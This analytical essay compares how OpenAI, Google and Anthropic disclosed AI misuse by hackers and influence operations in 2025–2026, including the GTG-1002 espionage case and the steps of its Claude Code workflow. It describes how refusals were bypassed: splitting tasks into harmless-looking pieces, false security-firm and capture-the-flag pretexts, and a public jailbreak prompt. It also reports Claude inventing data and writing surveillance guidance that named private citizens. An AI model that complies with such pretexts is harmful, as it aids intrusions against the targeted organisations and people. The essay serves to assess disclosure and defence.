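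In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed a threat actor had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. This one let an attacker who already had a valid username and password skip two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for administering computer systems. Criminals planned to use it against many targets at once. GTIG told the software's maker about the flaw and thought this might have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own mistakes probably also hindered the attack.

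GTIG had "high confidence" that the criminals had used an AI model, though probably not Gemini. The script had textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and a made-up severity score, all typical of code from a language model. This is good evidence that AI wrote the script but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. On the second point, GTIG argued that language models are better than conventional scanning tools at spotting logic errors like this one. If a model did find the flaw, the case would pass OpenAI's test, because an undisclosed flaw is not available from public sources.

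Anthropic reported further cases in September. Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, had Claude search security products and network equipment for weaknesses around the clock. According to Anthropic, they found several previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in one major security product and confirmed them in their own laboratory. A separate workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. In another case, a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and the exploit worked against at least four sites. Anthropic did not say whether Claude or the hacktivist had discovered that flaw.

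Anthropic wrote that none of the hacking operations in its September report depended on an entirely novel technique. An attacker can find a new flaw with familiar methods, so whether these cases count as novel depends on whether one judges the method or the result. Anthropic now defined uplift as the additional harm that AI made possible and judged it by speed, scale and depth.

OpenAI's public position has changed less. When OpenAI announced its February 2026 report, it stressed that threat actors typically combine AI with traditional tools such as websites and social media accounts. The announcement neither repeated nor withdrew the earlier finding on novel capability.

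The largest change in 2026 was in AI's role in carrying out attacks. Anthropic said that AI had directly carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations it described. The hacktivist, working alone, tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14. These figures are more informative than the count of 17 potentially affected organisations in the 2025 extortion case, because they separate targets from successful break-ins. They still do not show how many people the same work would have needed without AI.

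Google's later reports also described AI giving attackers more help. According to the security news site CyberInsider, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) described in September how a criminal had used a group of AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, GTIG's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said that attackers' operations had benefited but did not say by how much. In November, GTIG wrote that agentic threat activity, meaning attacks in which AI systems act with some independence, had crossed "a significant threshold". *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reported that one such system had turned software flaws into working attacks on real targets.

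A person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins that Anthropic reported in 2026, so greater AI autonomy does not by itself mean greater harm. Even in the more automated operations, people generally chose the targets, reviewed what the AI had found and decided how to make money from it.

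## What each company discloses and what outsiders can check

OpenAI writes up its hacking and influence cases under four headings. "Actor" covers who was probably behind the accounts, "Behavior" how those people operated, "Completions" what they used the model to produce, and "Impact" the results and OpenAI's response. The fixed format makes gaps easy to spot. For the Russian-speaking malware developer in the October report, the "Impact" section mentions the bans and the lack of novel capability but doesn't mention victims. The sections on scams and Chinese surveillance don't use the headings and cover several actors at once.

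In its January report, Google Threat Intelligence Group sorted prompts by country and by stage of attack. One chart briefly describes what people asked Gemini at each stage, from reconnaissance to data theft. They asked, for example, how to install an Outlook plug-in silently on every computer in a network and how to upload large files to OneDrive. A reader can see that state hackers used Gemini throughout their attacks but can't follow one operation from start to finish. Google's November report is closer to a set of case studies, most of them about a named group or program.

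Anthropic describes what an actor did and then draws broader conclusions, which sometimes go well beyond the case. After its November espionage case, it concluded that less experienced groups with fewer resources could now potentially carry out similar attacks, even though it described the hackers in that case as well resourced and professionally coordinated.

In August Anthropic labelled its sample prompts and ransom notes "simulated". They illustrate roughly what the threats looked like, but they aren't evidence for Anthropic's account, and nobody can compare them with a note that a victim received. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the originals, which could have exposed victims or given other criminals working instructions.

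### What an outsider can check

The last 2025 report from each company gives outsiders different things to work with:

| | OpenAI, October | Google Threat Intelligence Group, November | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named groups | Yes, including names used by security firms | Yes, such as APT28, APT41 and APT42 | Only Anthropic's own label, GTG-1002 |
| Accounts, posts and websites | Screenshots of posts, a website and audience figures | None; GTIG did not find the articles written with Gemini online | None |
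| Indicators of compromise | Shared with industry partners | Some file details and prompts from malware | Shared privately |
| Victims of hacking | Types of target only | Types of target only | Types of target only |
| Outside research | Trellix, Proofpoint, Volexity, VIGINUM and others | Ukraine's CERT-UA | None |

Influence operations are the easiest cases to check because their output is public. The Philippine news site Philstar.com independently found part of a network that OpenAI thought came from China. The network's X accounts were still running after OpenAI banned the network's ChatGPT accounts. Philstar.com's work supports OpenAI's finding that the network existed, but only OpenAI could see that ChatGPT had written the posts.

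Outsiders can compare a company's description of hacking with malware they already have. OpenAI noted that code from one group of Chinese-language users overlapped with a program that Volexity calls GOVERSHELL and Proofpoint calls HealthKick. In its Korean-language case, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had generated the malicious programs Trellix described. The link to Trellix's research helps identify the users but doesn't show that ChatGPT contributed to those attacks.

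PROMPTSTEAL, the malware that APT28 used against Ukraine, is the best-supported of Google's hacking cases. CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, reported the same program as LAMEHUG, and Google Threat Intelligence Group published two of the prompts the malware sends to a language model. Anyone with a sample can check those prompts without access to Google's records, but outsiders would need those records to check what hackers typed into Gemini.

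### The Stop News correction

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories based on how far an operation spread. Category 1 content stays within one community on one platform. Category 2 covers activity on several platforms that does not spread significantly to real communities, and higher categories mean wider exposure.

In October 2024 OpenAI put the Russian operation Stop News in Category 3, largely because it seemed to have "information partnerships" with websites based in Britain. VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign interference online, and other researchers later showed that these partnerships were likely fictional. The operation had exploited flaws in the websites to add content without their administrators' knowledge. OpenAI explained this in its October 2025 report and lowered the rating to Category 2.

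Outsiders could find OpenAI's mistake because it concerned public websites, which they could see as well as OpenAI could. They would have much more trouble finding a mistake about what someone had typed into ChatGPT.

OpenAI also published audience figures, so readers can judge the new rating. The operation's main X account on Africa had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Its YouTube channel listed about 255,000 views across 50 videos, which may seem high for Category 2, but OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone had re-shared the videos or that news media had cited them.

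### Refusals, workarounds and bans

OpenAI and Google emphasized what their models refused more. In October, OpenAI wrote that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests". But the Russian-speaking malware developer got around those refusals by asking for harmless-looking pieces of code. A high refusal rate for blunt requests would therefore be weak evidence of how well the safeguards work against someone who splits up the task.

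Google Threat Intelligence Group described similar refusals in January. One state-backed group pasted in a public jailbreak prompt and asked for a tool to overwhelm websites with traffic. Gemini refused, and the user gave up. In another attempt, Gemini wrote Python code to convert text between two formats but refused to write the same code in VBScript. The safeguard stopped the user, but it may not have been responding to what the code did.

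Google's November report describes a clearer failure. Gemini refused to identify weaknesses in a system that a Chinese-linked hacker had compromised, then helped when the hacker claimed to be in a capture-the-flag contest. The hacker later used the same excuse when asking for help with phishing and other attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group disabled the assets behind the activity and wrote that Google had strengthened its classifiers and the model. The report gives similar assurances for most of its other cases, without test results.

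Anthropic wrote more, and more frankly, about misuse that succeeded. In the November espionage case, the hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic detected the activity because it went on for so long, then banned the accounts and improved its classifiers for hacking. But it, too, published no evidence that the improved classifiers would have stopped the attack.

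### What the companies stand to gain

All three companies have an interest in being seen to catch threat actors, and each has other interests of its own. OpenAI's October report opens with the company's policy aim of building "democratic AI" and a reference to its proposals for the US government's AI Action Plan. The section on Chinese surveillance returns to the same theme. Cases about authoritarian governments support OpenAI's policy position, and this may have influenced which cases it published. But OpenAI also exposed the marketing company that promoted the elected president of the Philippines, which fits the theme less well.

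Google sells security services, and its November report has a "Contact Us & Get a Demo" invitation near the top. Alarming findings may help sell those services, but Google also wants customers to believe that Gemini is safe, so readers can't tell from these interests whether any bias would lead it to overstate or understate the threat. CERT-UA's work on PROMPTSTEAL is better evidence about that malware than Google's motives are.

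Anthropic sells Claude for defensive security work. In its November report, Anthropic argued that the abilities that made Claude useful to the hackers also made it "crucial for cyber defense", and said that its own investigators had used it extensively. A story about a highly capable Claude supports that argument, but it also embarrasses Anthropic, which had to admit that hackers had used its product to break into other organisations.

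### The November 2025 espionage case

Anthropic reported the most serious misuse that any of the companies disclosed in 2025, and it is among the hardest to check. In mid-September the company detected hackers using Claude Code to break into networks. It spent ten days mapping the campaign, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. It called the group GTG-1002 and had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored it.

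The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, though it said the hackers had gained access to major technology companies and government agencies. Some news coverage confused the organisations targeted with those breached. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, for example, opens by saying the group breached at least 30 organisations.

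The hackers had built a framework that connected Claude Code to security tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to other software. An attack went roughly like this:

1. A person entered a target, and Claude mapped its systems and looked for weaknesses.
2. Claude wrote and tested code to exploit a weakness, and a person decided whether to go ahead.
3. Claude broke in, collected passwords and tried them on other systems. A person approved access to the most sensitive ones.
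4. Claude searched databases and sorted the data by its value as intelligence. A person approved what to steal.
5. Claude documented the attack so that other operators could continue it.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In its shorter summary of the case, Anthropic said people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

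The estimate seems to cover running the attacks but not preparing for them. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part and that people had done it. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI. The shorter summary attributes 80–90% "of the campaign" to AI, which is a broader claim than the full report's and fits poorly with Klein's description.

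Anthropic based the estimate on the speed, number and pattern of requests, but did not publish the calculation. Its summary originally described thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even the lower rate suggests that nobody was typing each request by hand, but it doesn't show how much of the decision-making came from Claude and how much from the hackers' framework, which tracked the attack and moved it from one phase to the next.

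Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. For example, it claimed to have login details that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic did not give an error rate, so it is unclear how much of the work Anthropic credited to Claude was useful.

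The full report contains almost no evidence for the attribution to China. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. He also said the hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday, but that he could not disclose everything. The overlap with known hackers is potentially strong evidence, but outsiders cannot assess it without the details.

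Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a major American model when they had their own private models. She suggested they might have wanted to be noticed. But OpenAI and Google had also reported Chinese state-linked hackers using their chatbots, so the choice of Claude is weak evidence against attributing the attack to China.

### The dispute over missing indicators

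Security researchers objected that Anthropic's report had no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let others detect an attack. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an article on the University of Melbourne's website, explains that investigators usually publish them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant, "Kostas T", who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

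Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, made a similar complaint on LinkedIn. According to CyberScoop, he wrote that there was "nothing in the report" that defenders could act on, and that existing tools could detect the techniques. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. She wrote that it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and which the hackers could have done with standard tools.

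Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but had chosen not to publish them. On its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic says it shares findings with governments, partners and the public "when relevant", which lets Anthropic decide when to share them.

Beaumont was right about the public report. Private sharing may protect Anthropic's partners, but it leaves out organisations without an agreement and gives the public no way to check the case. If Anthropic had published the indicators, an organisation that found one of the hackers' addresses in its records could have confirmed an intrusion, but not whether Claude or a person had directed it. The prompts and failures Easterly asked for would be better evidence of Claude's role.

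Anthropic largely agreed with Beaumont about the techniques. It wrote that the hackers had relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, although it listed only types of tool, such as network scanners and password crackers. The campaign might therefore not meet OpenAI's test for novel capability. Anthropic's main claim was that Claude had done most of the work, and the use of familiar techniques isn't evidence against that.

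### Disclosure in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report discloses much more. It covers seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and illicit distillation, which means training a model on another company's model without permission. Most of the main hacking cases include indicators. A fraud case about dating apps, in which AI personas posed as real people, includes web domains, a server address and app package names.

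Outsiders can also check more of the influence cases. Anthropic named companies that it linked to operations, such as LKM Company in France and BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri in Turkey. It published a post from Sputnik Africa's X account that exactly matched text written by Claude. Some cases drew on other organisations' work. A tip from OpenAI led to the discovery of a network in Kenya, and Microsoft had already described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks in a Russian espionage case.

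Anthropic now uses the Breakout Scale, but perhaps not in the same way as OpenAI. It put an operation producing fake news in Bangladesh in Category 3 because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms. But it found no evidence that the content had reached an audience beyond those accounts, which seems closer to OpenAI's description of Category 2. The two companies' ratings may therefore not be directly comparable.

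Anthropic was more specific about its safeguards, too. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into smaller sessions. In a Chinese surveillance case, Claude first refused to produce a report on suppressing unrest. After further prompting, it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control".

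Important details are still missing. Anthropic usually described hacking victims only by type, such as "an airline". In the biological cases, it withheld the names of institutions and countries because the people involved were working scientists whom it was not accusing of intending harm. Withholding the names is a reasonable way to protect them, but it makes some of the potentially most dangerous cases very hard to check.

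Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the distillation cases, because the seven Chinese AI labs it accused compete with it. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. Anthropic described the methods and gave numbers of fraudulent accounts, but readers have to rely largely on its judgment of who controlled those accounts.

By February 2026 Google was calling its threat report quarterly. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises an Anthropic analysis of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of them, or 67.3%, had used AI to write malware or other offensive tools. These figures are a better guide to typical misuse than a few selected cases, but they cover only the accounts that Anthropic caught.

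The September report adds little about the 2025 espionage case. Anthropic wrote that many other actors had since adopted the same way of working, but it did not name any of the organisations that GTG-1002 had breached. It called the case a "suspected state-sponsored campaign", which is more cautious than its original wording, and did not say whether its confidence had changed.
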